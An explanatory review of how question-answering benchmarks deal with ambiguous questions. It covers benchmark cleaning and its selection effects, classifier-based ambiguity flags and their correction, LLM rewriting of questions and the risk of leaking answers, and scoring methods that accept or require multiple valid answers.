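Suppose that each model chooses the gold reading with probability m and then answers correctly. If k models choose independently, the question escapes inspection with probability mᵏ:

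| Chance of choosing the gold reading | 5 models | 10 models | 20 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 82% | 67% |

Cleaning almost never misses questions with two equally popular readings. The ambiguous questions it does miss nearly always have one dominant reading, and these lower scores the least. The missed questions therefore hardly affect the scores of the models used in the cleaning.

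Models learn from similar text and so tend to make the same assumptions, so more ambiguous questions probably go undetected than the table suggests. A person or a later model with different assumptions would lose points on these questions. Because the benchmark is supposed to be clean, whoever reads the score would be more likely than before to blame the model.

Unread items make up 78 of the 164 items that remained in SQuAD 2.0 (48%), compared with 26% in HotpotQA and 14% in DROP. Checking them would take little work. If someone read all 78 in SQuAD 2.0 and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 4% of such items in the full dataset are faulty.

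### Why scores rise after cleaning

Scores on all three sets rose steeply after the cleaning. Vendrow and colleagues report the average number of errors per model before and after:

| | Errors before | Errors after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 26.4 of 250 | 2.3 of 184 | 89.4% | 98.8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.2 of 250 | 9.9 of 164 | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DROP | 28.4 of 250 | 6.6 of 209 | 88.6% | 96.8% |

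Differences in answer wording explain little of this, because the researchers used a language model (GPT-4o) to accept equivalent answers when they counted errors on the original items.

The paper concludes that faulty items caused 91% of the errors on HotpotQA, 82% on SQuAD 2.0 and 77% on DROP. These percentages are the share of errors that disappeared when the items were removed, so they include errors where the model's answer was wrong under every reading of the question. For example, if a model misread the passage about the Edict, the paper would still attribute the error to the benchmark.

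There is also a selection effect. People could remove a question only if some model had got it wrong, so the removed questions were all among those models do worst on. Scores would have risen even if the removals had nothing to do with the quality of the questions.

For SQuAD 2.0, all of the average model's 56.2 errors fall within the 172 items that people read. If they had removed half of those items at random, about 28 errors would have remained among 164 items, and accuracy would have risen from 77.5% to 82.9%. About a third of the actual rise of 16.4 points could therefore come from selection alone. The same calculation gives a rise of only 0.9 points for HotpotQA and 0.3 points for DROP, because people read most of the items in those sets and removed a smaller share of them.

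Reviewers' choices can inflate scores more than the coin toss does, because a question that most models miss looks suspicious even if it is merely hard. If the reviewers had removed the questions that models missed most often, without reading them, scores could have risen as much as they did. The higher scores are therefore not evidence that the removed questions were bad. That evidence has to come from the reviewers' reasons, and the examples that Vendrow and colleagues print are convincing.

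The evidence would be stronger if other people had judged the same questions. The paper does compare its decisions with another team's on 100 high-school mathematics questions. They differed on one, where the other team had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. But agreement is easier to reach on these questions because few are faulty, and the researchers removed only 2 of 270. Judging whether a reading-comprehension question is too open-ended leaves more room for disagreement.

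Changes to the gold lists also favor higher scores. Adding an answer can only raise scores. Replacing a wrong gold answer can lower the score of a model that had matched it, but the reviewers found such answers only if another model had disagreed. If all the models made the same mistake as the annotators, the wrong answer stayed in the list and they all kept credit for it.

The same problem affects recent audits of much harder tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked several physics benchmarks, and the paper concludes that faulty items and marking had led to scores that substantially understated what leading models can do. On the corrected subsets, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems at least once in four attempts. The experts dropped the faulty items from four of the benchmarks, and the paper warns that the old and new scores may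 not be strictly comparable because they are for different sets of questions.

A third score, on the retained items with their original gold answers, would make the comparison much clearer. The difference between this score and the original comes entirely from removing items, and the rest of the change comes from new gold answers. Haas and colleagues did something similar for SimpleQA Verified, reporting one model's score separately after removing questions and after changing gold answers.

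### What the remaining errors mean

After cleaning, Vendrow and colleagues treat every remaining error as a genuine model failure. Most of their examples support this. One DROP item describes seven touchdowns and field goals over four quarters, and several models add up the second-half points incorrectly.

An item from SQuAD 2.0 is harder to judge. According to the passage, builders must check where the utility lines are before digging a foundation, which makes damage to the lines less likely. The question is "What does digging a foundation prevent damage to?" The gold response is that the passage gives no answer, since digging doesn't prevent damage. Of the 24 models in the study, 20 gave an answer such as "utility lines".

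Taken literally, the question has a false presupposition, and the models should have noticed. But many people would assume that the questioner meant the checks before digging and had worded it badly, and they would answer as the models did. If that is a reasonable reading, the cleaned benchmark still contains an ambiguous question, which accounts for about 0.8 of the average model's 9.9 errors. The reviewers read this question and decided to keep it, so the blind spot doesn't explain why it remained.

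Unanswerable questions may also explain why OpenAI's o3-mini made 35 errors on the 164 SQuAD 2.0 items, more than any other model, but only 2 on HotpotQA and 3 on DROP. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 3 on SQuAD 2.0. A model that tends to give an answer would do badly on questions where the correct response is to decline, even if its reading comprehension is good.

The cleaned sets are too small to measure very low error rates precisely. The strongest model, o1 at its high setting, made no errors on the 184 HotpotQA items, but with so few items its true error rate could still be as high as 1.6%. Vendrow and colleagues say they can't reliably distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 1% of the time.

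All these scores are for models available in January 2025, which newer models have long since surpassed. The scores are still useful evidence about the questions, since ambiguous items remain ambiguous, but they are weak evidence of how well current models read.

The name "platinum" has spread to other datasets. *Panini* (2026), a paper about giving language models a structured memory, tests systems on "platinum" versions of MuSiQue and 2Wiki. It uses them because they include unanswerable questions, and it reports separate scores for answerable and unanswerable ones. Readers who see the word "platinum" should therefore check what the builders did to the questions.

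### Asking models to flag ambiguity

Researchers can ask models directly whether a question is ambiguous, instead of waiting for them to disagree. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Robustness*, though ambiguity was not their main subject. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless words before questions from four benchmarks. Average scores barely moved, but the answers to some questions changed a lot. One possible explanation was that these questions were ambiguous.

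To test it, they had three judge models flag ambiguous or underspecified questions, then scored each of the 1,690 questions from 0 to 3 by the number of judges that flagged it. No judge flagged 57.9% of the questions, and all three flagged 5.3%. The remaining 36.8% had one or two flags.

The number of questions counted as ambiguous therefore depends heavily on how many flags are required. If one flag is enough, 42.1% of the questions are ambiguous, eight times as many as if the vote has to be unanimous. In a benchmark of 500 questions, the one-flag rule would remove about 210, compared with about 27 under the unanimous rule.

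Based on these shares, pairs of judges gave the same verdict on about 75% of the questions on average. Much of that is agreement by chance, since most verdicts were "not ambiguous". Kappa, which corrects for chance, is between 0.15 and 0.41, depending on how many of the disputed questions had one flag and how many had two. The human raters in the EfficientQA competition reached 0.23, so the models may be no more consistent than people.

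The flags had almost no correlation with the instability, about −0.01 with the direction of the change in accuracy and about 0.02 with its size. A model's uncertainty without the extra text correlated more strongly with the size of the change, at 0.21 in the more careful version of the analysis.

This doesn't prove that the flags were wrong, because a model that always chooses the same reading will answer an ambiguous question consistently, with or without distracting text. But it doesn't support the flags either, since one might have expected some relation if the flagged questions had two evenly balanced readings. None of the four benchmarks supplies a passage, and Google's researchers had already removed ambiguous questions from one of them, SimpleQA Verified. The shares may be quite different for reading comprehension, where the passage can settle what a question means.

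### Testing the flags against people

Only a comparison with human judgments can show which threshold is right. The most direct test so far, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used 800 hand-labelled questions, but a model wrote them for a study of reasoning, and they had no passages. Huang and colleagues' classifier, which judges a question by its wording alone, is a similar kind of flag.

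The platinum data provide another test, although Vendrow and colleagues don't present them as one. They flagged an item if at least one model got it wrong. Reviewers then read every flagged item and removed 50% of them in SQuAD 2.0, 33% in HotpotQA and 19% in DROP. Even in SQuAD 2.0, half of the flagged items were usable, some after a change to the gold list. Removing all flagged items automatically would have left 78 of the 250 SQuAD 2.0 items and only 30 of the DROP items, and every model in the study would have scored 100% on the remaining items.

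Neither of these tests measures how many ambiguous questions a flag misses. To find out, people would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged questions.

A flag is also easier to check if the model has to justify it. A2Search, for example, accepted a second answer only if there was evidence for it. A reviewer who receives two readings, two answers and the supporting sentences can decide in about a minute whether both readings are reasonable. If the model outputs only "ambiguous", the reviewer has to find the second reading alone, and there may not be one, because the model may have flagged the question only because it was hard.

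## Rewriting questions so that one answer is right

Maintainers can rewrite an ambiguous question instead of removing it, which keeps both the item and its gold answer in the benchmark. AmbigNQ's workers did this by hand, writing a version of the question for each answer they had found and changing as few words as possible. In recent experiments, language models rewrite the questions after being given the gold answers. Scores usually rise afterwards, but it is hard to tell whether the questions became clearer or just easier.

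### What a good rewrite must do

Suppose the gold answer to "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" is 91.5, which is correct for Clay Matthews III but not for his father. A good rewrite has to meet three requirements:

- It keeps the intent. A question about Matthews's tackles would be clear, but nobody asked it.
- It excludes the other answers. Adding "III" rules out the father's 69.5 sacks.
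- It doesn't give the answer away. Asking about "the Clay Matthews with over 90 sacks" identifies the right man but reveals most of the answer.

In the earlier score formula, a good rewrite raises m, the chance of choosing the gold reading, to almost 1 and doesn't change p, the chance of then answering correctly. A rewrite that gives a hint raises p as well, and one that changes the question's intent replaces p with the chance of answering a different question. Because the score after rewriting measures only the product p × m, a higher score doesn't show that the rewrite was good.

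The requirements can conflict, because a detail that rules out a rival answer often also hints at the right one. Adding "Harvard University" to the SQuAD question "What individual is the school named after?" makes the question clear but nearly gives away the answer.

### Making sentences stand alone

Researchers had already studied a similar problem with ordinary sentences. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as rewriting a sentence so that readers can interpret it without any context. The new sentence must be true under the same conditions as the original was when read after the preceding text.

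In one example, a paragraph about Croatia's football team contains the sentence "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The rewrite replaces "Their" with the team's name and adds "in the FIFA World Cup". Other common edits complete a partial name or delete a word such as "therefore" that refers back to an earlier sentence.

In the training data, annotators edited 60% of the sentences, left 31% unchanged and judged 9% impossible to rewrite with small edits. They averaged four minutes per sentence. The researchers chose Wikipedia after a pilot showed that news and literature were much harder, so the success rate is probably lower for other kinds of text.

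The definition works well for SQuAD, where the paragraph determines what the question means, but less well for search questions. The person who asked about the US hockey team had no paragraph in mind, so there is no original context whose meaning the rewrite could preserve, and someone has to choose an interpretation before rewriting the question.

Choi and colleagues also leave "thus far" unchanged, because they assume that the time and place of reading stay the same. A benchmark can remain in use for years, so its builders can't assume this and must add dates.

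*Husky* (2024) applied the idea to questions from DROP, using GPT-3.5 to rewrite them. The model changed "How many total points were scored in the game?" to specify the game between the Dallas Cowboys and the Seattle Seahawks in which Steven Hauschka kicked a 24-yard field goal. The instructions banned any added detail that directly answers the question. The field goal identifies the game without revealing the total, but it would give away an answer if the question were about who kicked field goals.

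*SciDQA* (2024) describes a dataset built from peer reviewers' questions about scientific papers. Annotators added missing context to the questions, and the paper reports a 16.3-point difference in perplexity as a sign of better quality. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, so it can indicate fluency but not whether a question has one answer.

### Checking that the rival answer no longer fits

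*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct test, using questions about pictures. It started with a dataset in which up to ten people had answered each question. Asked "What kind of flowers are these?", some had answered "daisy" and others "purple". Workers grouped the answers by the question people seemed to be answering, then rewrote the question for each group. This produced 629 rewritten questions for 241 picture-question pairs.

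The researchers tested 100 examples, each with the original question, a person's rewrite and a rewrite by a model trained for the purpose. They paired every version with two answers, the intended one and a competing one from another group, and asked new raters whether each answer was appropriate. For "What species of flowers are these?", raters should accept "daisy" and reject "purple".

Raters accepted the two answers to the original questions about equally often. Whether people or the model rewrote the questions, raters then accepted the intended answer significantly more often than the rival. The model's rewrites fitted the intended answer slightly less well than people's did.

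A strength of this design is that it shows raters the rival answer, so a rater who sees "purple" doesn't have to discover the second reading alone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that once they had settled on one interpretation of a question, it became harder and harder to see another.

However, the test can't detect a rival answer that nobody has listed, or a question that gives away its own answer. "Are the people in the park or on the beach?" would pass with the answer "park". An early version of the researchers' model had a related fault. Given the answer "park", it turned "Where are the people sitting?" into "What kind of park is this?" The researchers reduced the problem by forcing each rewrite to reuse a noun phrase from the original question.

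### Huang and colleagues' classifier

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether rewriting underspecified questions raises benchmark scores. To find such questions, they first prompted ten open-weight language models to label each question as fully specified or underspecified from its text alone. They compared the models on 855 questions from three existing datasets, about half of them underspecified, and on 150 others that a researcher trained in formal linguistics had checked against the four linguistic types.

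Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models, did best on average, with 71% accuracy on the larger set and 77% on the expert-checked one. The expert-checked set has 150 questions, so the 95% confidence interval around 77% runs from about 70% to 83%. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because the researchers used the same questions to choose the best model and to report its accuracy. Lee, Park and colleagues call direct prompting unreliable for detecting ambiguity, even with strong models.

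Huang and colleagues then ran the classifier on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the quiz dataset TriviaQA, and on all 824 questions in FRAMES, which require combining several facts. It flagged 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions, with the other two datasets in between. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 gives a wider range, from 16% to over 60%.

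GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all the questions without passages. Both scored significantly lower on the flagged questions in every dataset. The flagged questions could also be harder in other ways, so this alone doesn't show that ambiguity lowered the scores.

### Correcting the flagged shares

A classifier that is right 77% of the time makes many false alarms, so the flagged share isn't the share of underspecified questions. A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, corrects for this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of underspecified questions that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of clear questions that it leaves alone. If θ is the true share of underspecified questions, then:

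flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Huang and colleagues report overall accuracy but not these two rates. If both were 0.77, the estimate for FRAMES would be (0.534 − 0.23) ÷ 0.54, or about 56%, close to the flagged share. For TriviaQA it would be (0.159 − 0.23) ÷ 0.54, or about −13%.

A negative share is impossible, so the assumption must be wrong for TriviaQA. With a specificity of 0.77, the classifier would flag 23% of the questions even if every one were clear, but it flagged only 15.9%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states that the correction works only if the flagged share is at least 1 − specificity. The classifier's specificity on TriviaQA must therefore be at least about 0.84.

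The error rates therefore differ between datasets, and nobody knows what they are for FRAMES. In the table, sensitivity stays at 0.77 while specificity varies.

| Specificity | True share in TriviaQA | True share in FRAMES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | impossible | 13% |
| 0.60 | impossible | 36% |
| 0.77 | impossible | 56% |
| 0.85 | 1% | 62% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 67% |

The classifier flagged 53.4% of FRAMES, so the share of questions that are actually underspecified could be anywhere from about an eighth to two thirds. Low specificity is plausible on FRAMES, because the classifier may flag questions that are complicated but clear. It flagged a question about who was King of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in American history, partly because the answer would depend on the year of the attack, which the reader is supposed to find out.

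Checking about 100 flagged and 100 unflagged questions by hand in each dataset would greatly narrow these ranges.

### Rewriting with the gold answer

Huang and colleagues next had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite every flagged question. The models received the original question, the gold answer and the classifier's reasons for flagging the question. They were told to keep the core intent, add the necessary context, remove whatever was underspecified and make sure the gold answer fitted without dispute. The instructions didn't forbid giving the answer away.

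The two models then swapped questions. GPT-4o answered the ones that Gemini had rewritten, and Gemini answered GPT-4o's. This prevents a model from benefiting because it wrote the question itself. The researchers scored the answers by token-level F1 and with a judge model:

| Dataset | Answering model | F1 before | F1 after | Judge score before | Judge score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
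| Natural Questions | GPT-4o | 37.0 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 73.4 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.8 | 50.0 | 54.9 | 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 34.6 | 51.8 | 42.2 | 61.3 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.2 | 50.6 | 45.3 | 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 75.8 | 83.6 | 84.3 | 92.8 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0 | 74.4 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 24.4 | 41.6 | 27.2 | 51.5 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.1 | 46.5 | 42.0 | 54.6 |

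Scores rose in every case except Gemini's F1 on TriviaQA, where the judge score still rose. The researchers had expected smaller gains on TriviaQA because quiz questions usually already contain enough information.

These gains apply only to the flagged questions. If scores on the unflagged questions stayed the same, rewriting would raise GPT-4o's F1 by about 9 points on all of FRAMES and about 1 point on all of TriviaQA.

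The same classifier labelled between 72% and 86% of the rewritten questions fully specified. This is weak confirmation, because the rewriter was given the problems the classifier had flagged and could tailor the questions to pass the classifier's check.

### Did clearer questions raise the scores?

Huang and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures come from unclear questions rather than the models' limitations. Their numbers are consistent with that. If rewriting raised m to 1 and left p unchanged, GPT-4o would originally have chosen the gold reading for 37.0 ÷ 57.3, or about 65%, of the flagged questions in Natural Questions, which is plausible. The researchers rewrote all the flagged questions, not just those the models had missed, which avoids the selection effect that inflated scores on the platinum benchmarks.

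But the gains are also consistent with the rewriter making the questions easier. Huang and colleagues considered one version of this objection, that the rewriter copied words from the gold answer into the question. They measured the overlap between questions and gold answers in three ways and found that it was low, below 0.1 on all measures. (Three of the values in their results are in fact slightly above that.)

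A rewritten question can contain the answer and still have low overlap with it, because the question is much longer. One of the measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words in both combined. If a question of 20 distinct words contains a two-word answer, the similarity is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. An average below 0.1 therefore doesn't rule out that many rewrites contain the answer. The share of rewrites that contain the full gold answer would be a better measure.

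The HotpotQA results are better evidence that copied words can't explain all of the gain. Word overlap didn't rise significantly in one of the two sets of rewrites, yet both models scored at least 9 points higher.

A rewriter that knows the answer can also help without using any of its words. Huang and colleagues print eight rewrites that turned a wrong answer into a right one, and these five show what can happen:

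| Original question, in short | Gold answer | What the rewriter did | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which month came second in the Roman calendar? | April | Specified the early calendar, which began in March | Resolves a real ambiguity, but leaves an easy question |
| What informal term covers Rutgers and many Ivy League schools? | Colonial colleges | Mentioned their founding "during the colonial period" | Gives away half the answer |
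| Who was King of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day attack in the US? | King Prajadhipok | Named the attack and its date | Removes a step of the research |
| What was the code name of the barge that provided hot meals? | Operation Neptune | Asked for the code name of the naval part of the Normandy landings | Asks about an operation instead of a barge |
| Who wrote "The Wedding March", also known as "Here Comes The Bride"? | Felix Mendelssohn | Named *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and dropped the second title | Hides a mistake, since "Here Comes The Bride" is by Wagner |

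The rewriter can also introduce mistakes. In a question about a vaccine, the classifier's reasoning called the composer Franz Liszt's father "Franz Liszt Sr.", although his name was Adam, and the rewriter copied the wrong name into the question. The rewrite also named the disease, typhoid fever, which readers of the original question had to work out.

These examples show that higher scores can have several causes, but not how common such problems are, because Huang and colleagues chose them to illustrate success. The researchers describe the experiment as an upper-bound analysis and say that people should review the rewrites, partly to catch questions that have become trivial.

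They also didn't rewrite any clear questions as a control. Rewriting can raise accuracy in general. *Rephrase and Respond* (2023) reported that language models answered more accurately when a model had rephrased the questions, even though the rephrasing model wasn't given the answers. If accuracy rises as much on clear questions as on flagged ones, the improvement can't come mainly from removing ambiguity.

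### A rewrite fitted to a doubtful answer

The question "Who is the richest club in the championship?" illustrates another risk. The gold answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o first answered Leicester City. Gemini rewrote the question to ask which club in the English Premier League had the highest revenue according to recent financial reports. GPT-4o then answered Manchester City and received full credit.

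The rewrite resolves the two main ambiguities by naming a league and a measure of wealth. But it names the wrong league if the user meant the second-division Championship. The rewriter had to choose a competition in which Manchester City play because the question had to fit the gold answer. It also chose revenue over the owner's fortune without evidence that the user meant revenue.

The higher score therefore isn't evidence that GPT-4o had misunderstood the original question. It answered for one league and then, after the rewrite, for another, and both answers may have been reasonable. If the gold answer had been Leicester City, the rewriter would presumably have asked about the second division, and that would have counted as a success too.

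A rewriter with these instructions can make almost any gold answer look right, including a wrong one. Another question in Natural Questions, "Who owns the majority of the US debt?", has the gold answer "Japan and China", but those two countries don't own most of it. GPT-4o's rewrite drops the word "majority" and asks for the two foreign countries with the largest holdings, which makes the answer defensible. An auditor who reads only the rewritten question can't tell that the gold answer was wrong for the original.

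The gold answer needs checking before anyone rewrites the question. For Natural Questions, a person can use the original Wikipedia page to see which reading the annotator had in mind, then decide whether the answer is correct under that reading. A question that mentions "recent financial reports" also needs a date, because the phrase will refer to different reports in a few years, and Manchester City may no longer have the highest revenue.

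### Answer-free context

Majurski and Matuszek (2026), in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, took more precautions against giving the answer away. They wanted to know whether background information can help clarify a question even if it doesn't contain the answer. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A language model removes the answer from the passage that comes with each question but changes as little else as possible. The result is the answer-free context.
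2. Another model rewrites the question using this context, with repeated instructions not to reveal the answer. It also answers its own question, as a check that the topic hasn't changed.
3. A judge model compares the new question and answer with the originals and rates from 1 to 10 how far each question gives its answer away. The researchers discard a rewrite if it differs too much or gives away more than the original did.
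4. The models under test answer the rewritten question without the context.

They tested 19 models on 11 public datasets and four sets of questions they had generated from recent documents. Rewriting raised accuracy by an average of 13.0 percentage points. The gain was larger for GPT-5 mini on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by experts, where its accuracy rose from 13.9% to 37.2%.

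A rewritten question usually contains facts from the context, so a fairer comparison gives the model the original question together with the answer-free context. The rewritten question still did better by an average of 13.5 points, but the results varied by benchmark:

| Benchmarks | Compared with the original question alone | Compared with the original question plus context |
| --- | --- | --- |
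| Ten older public datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and Natural Questions | Higher for every model | Generally higher |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | Much higher for GPT-5 mini | No consistent gain |
| Four newly generated sets | Lower for some models | No consistent gain |

The doubling on Humanity's Last Exam therefore seems to come largely from the added background, because it helped about as much when the models received it with the original question. Majurski and Matuszek offer two explanations for the difference between the benchmarks, which the experiment can't separate. The newer benchmarks require more reasoning, but they are also the only ones published after the models' training data ends. On the older ones, a more detailed question might help a model recall something it saw in training.

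The rewriter receives the correct answer along with the context, even though the method's name suggests that it is answer-free. The models under test don't receive the answer. This undercuts the researchers' claim that the rewritten question and the original with context can be compared fairly because the rewriter uses only answer-free context.

In their own example, the original SQuAD 2.0 question is "What kind of lasers are crystals of zinc sufide [sic] used in?" The rewrite asks in which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum these lasers operate. The answer-free context mentions the crystals' use in lasers but not the spectrum, so the rewriter probably took that idea from the correct answer. The new question is clearer, since "kind" could refer to many properties of a laser, but it leaves only a few possible answers, such as infrared and ultraviolet.

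The judge model's ratings may not detect this kind of help. Its instructions define a giveaway as a question that contains the information required to answer it, but a question can narrow the possible answers without containing that information. Majurski and Matuszek describe the filtered benchmark as strictly more difficult than the original, which is hard to reconcile with a 13-point rise in accuracy.

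The same problem affects another of their findings. When they told the models to rewrite each question and then answer it in the same response, the gain disappeared. They conclude that rewriting and answering must be separate steps. But the separate rewriter was given the correct answer, which a model under test can't be, and that could explain the difference just as well.

Majurski and Matuszek rewrote all the questions, ambiguous or not, and gained an average of 13.0 points. This is similar to the average F1 gain of 11.4 points on Huang and colleagues' flagged questions. The models, datasets and scoring methods differ too much for a proper comparison, but the similar gains suggest that a rewriter that has access to the answer may help with clear questions too.

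### Separating clarity from hints

Researchers could easily run the missing control by applying the same rewriting instructions to clear questions that models find about as hard as the ambiguous ones. If scores rose 20 points on the ambiguous questions and 12 on the clear ones, removing ambiguity would account for only about 8 points of the gain. People should check which questions are ambiguous, because classifier errors would make the comparison less accurate.

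A statistical test in *CleanScore* (2026) could help find individual bad rewrites. Five models answered questions from two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and ARC (school science), in their original form and in two rewritten forms. If a rewrite leaks a hint, several models should get the original wrong and both rewrites right. *CleanScore* counts the questions where at least two models show this pattern and compares that count with the number expected by chance. GSM8K had two such questions, fewer than the 3.3 expected by chance, and ARC had none.

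The test can also find rewrites that make questions harder. In ARC, three questions became harder for several models when reworded, compared with 0.7 expected by chance, although the rewrites had kept all the information. For ambiguous questions, however, the test for hints can't distinguish a hint from a successful clarification, since both turn wrong answers into right ones, so it would be useful mainly on the clear questions in the control group.

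Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, used another kind of control to study rewritten passages. They deleted the gold answer from each passage and, in a separate test, a random phrase of the same length. Deleting the answer lowered F1 by 28 to 64 points more than deleting the random phrase. This is unsurprising because passages are supposed to contain the answer, but researchers could adapt the method to questions by deleting each added detail in turn. If a detail raises scores without excluding any rival answer, it is a hint. Searching only for the exact answer would miss hints that paraphrase it.

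Hiding the answer from the rewriter would be safer still. For *GroundEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a language model words the questions without seeing the correct answers. A program rejects any question that contains the answer and uses a fixed template if repeated attempts fail. A rewriter of ambiguous questions needs to know which reading to keep, but a person can specify that without giving the answer. For example, "the US men's ice hockey team" clarifies the hockey question without revealing 1960 or 1980.

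People also need to check the rewritten questions. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), GPT-5 rewrote 592 questions that had several valid answers so that only one of those answers, chosen at random, would fit. Most of the questions came from Natural Questions. Annotators checked each rewrite by searching the web. They accepted 497, edited 67 and rejected 28, so about one rewrite in six was faulty. The rewriting instructions called for a "distinctive clue" to the chosen answer, which makes the new questions more likely to contain a hint.

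The same study includes rewrites that need no such clue. For example, GPT-5 changed a question about the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War to "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Either faction is a correct answer to the new question, so the gold list has to include both. Annotators accepted 543 of the 592 rewrites of this kind unchanged and rejected one.

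## Keeping ambiguous questions and scoring every valid answer

Removing or rewriting ambiguous questions leaves a benchmark with clearer questions than people really ask. Builders can instead keep the questions as they are and change how they score responses. This keeps the benchmark realistic, but using a list of several valid answers distorts scores in new ways.

### The case for realistic questions

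People searching for information often don't know enough to ask a precise question. If benchmark builders remove all ambiguous questions, the score measures how well a model answers clearer questions than it will get in use. A model could score 95% and still serve many users badly, because the benchmark never tested whether the model mentions a second reading or asks which one the user meant.

How much this matters depends on the benchmark's purpose. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber distinguish two traditions in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* (2021). They name one after Cranfield University, where Cyril Cleverdon compared library card indexes. In this tradition a good system satisfies its users, so test questions should resemble users' questions, as they do in Natural Questions. They name the other after Manchester, where Alan Turing proposed his test of machine intelligence. In that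 tradition questions test what the answerer can do, as in a quiz or an exam.

Success in one tradition may not carry over to the other. After 122 answers, IBM's Watson had convinced the public that it was better than two *Jeopardy!* champions, but IBM struggled to turn it into a product. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber suggest that the switch from testing ability to serving users may be one reason.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, provide some evidence that clear and unclear requests can favour different models. They took queries from benchmarks for chatbots, such as "Is coffee good for you?", and added details about the user, such as having hypertension. People then compared responses from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to up to 100 queries:

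| Who saw the added details | Preferred GPT-4o | Preferred Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 40% | 49% |
| Only the human judges | 41% | 51% |
| The judges and the models | 53% | 33% |

The order reversed only when the models also saw the details and could adapt their responses, so GPT-4o was apparently better at using them. The sample is small, and these open-ended requests are very different from reading-comprehension questions. Still, a benchmark with only fully specified requests would have ranked GPT-4o above Gemini, and one with only the original queries would have reversed that ranking.

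One reply to the realism argument is that understanding a text and handling an unclear request are different abilities, which benchmark builders can score separately. If a model loses five points on a benchmark that mixes the two, the score doesn't show whether it misread the passages or answered about a different Clay Matthews from the one the asker meant.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking for clarification. They gave ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, 1,000 questions from AmbigNQ. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When asked to answer, they typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only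 about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Accuracy alone would not show this. Ambiguous questions are worth keeping because they make a benchmark more realistic, but their scores should be reported separately from those for clear questions.

### Accepting any listed answer

The simplest scoring method gives full credit for any answer on a list of valid answers. For example, one AmbigNQ question asks for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust. Its list contains mafic rocks, which dominate the oceanic crust, and granite, the most common rock in the continental crust. A model scores 1 for either answer.

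Accepting every listed answer keeps a model from scoring zero for a valid answer, provided the list is complete. It doesn't test whether the model detected the ambiguity, since a model that can answer for only one kind of crust gets the same score as one that can answer for both.

### Requiring every answer

In a stricter benchmark, *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022), a response should cover all the readings of a question. The benchmark pairs 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigNQ with paragraph-long answers by trained annotators. One question is "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" France had two rulers that year because of a revolution, so a good response names both and mentions the revolution to explain why there were two.

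ASQA's automatic scoring uses four measures:

- String match: the share of the listed short answers that appear word for word in the response.
- Disambig-F1: a reading-comprehension model trained on SQuAD 2.0 reads the response and tries to answer a clear version of the question for each reading. The score is the average token-level F1 of its answers.
- ROUGE-L: the overlap between the response and a human-written paragraph, based on the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. With two human paragraphs, the higher score counts.
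- DR, the overall score: √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L).

Because DR multiplies two scores, a model can't compensate for missing answers by imitating the annotators' style. Results on the development set were:

| | String match | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best model in 2022 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 43.0 | 33.7 |
| People who searched for the answers themselves | 51.8 | 39.0 | 45.8 | 42.3 |
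| People who had the list of answers | 98.4 | 77.4 | 49.4 | 61.8 |

People who had to find the readings themselves included only about half of the listed answers. They had no special training for the task, but the result suggests that requiring every valid answer is a very demanding standard, and that a model can miss some answers without misreading anything.

The Disambig-F1 of 77.4 reflects a limit of the automatic reader, which misses many answers that a human reader would accept. These paragraphs contained nearly all the short answers, and in a check of 45 questions, people judged that the paragraphs answered 94.3% of the clear versions.

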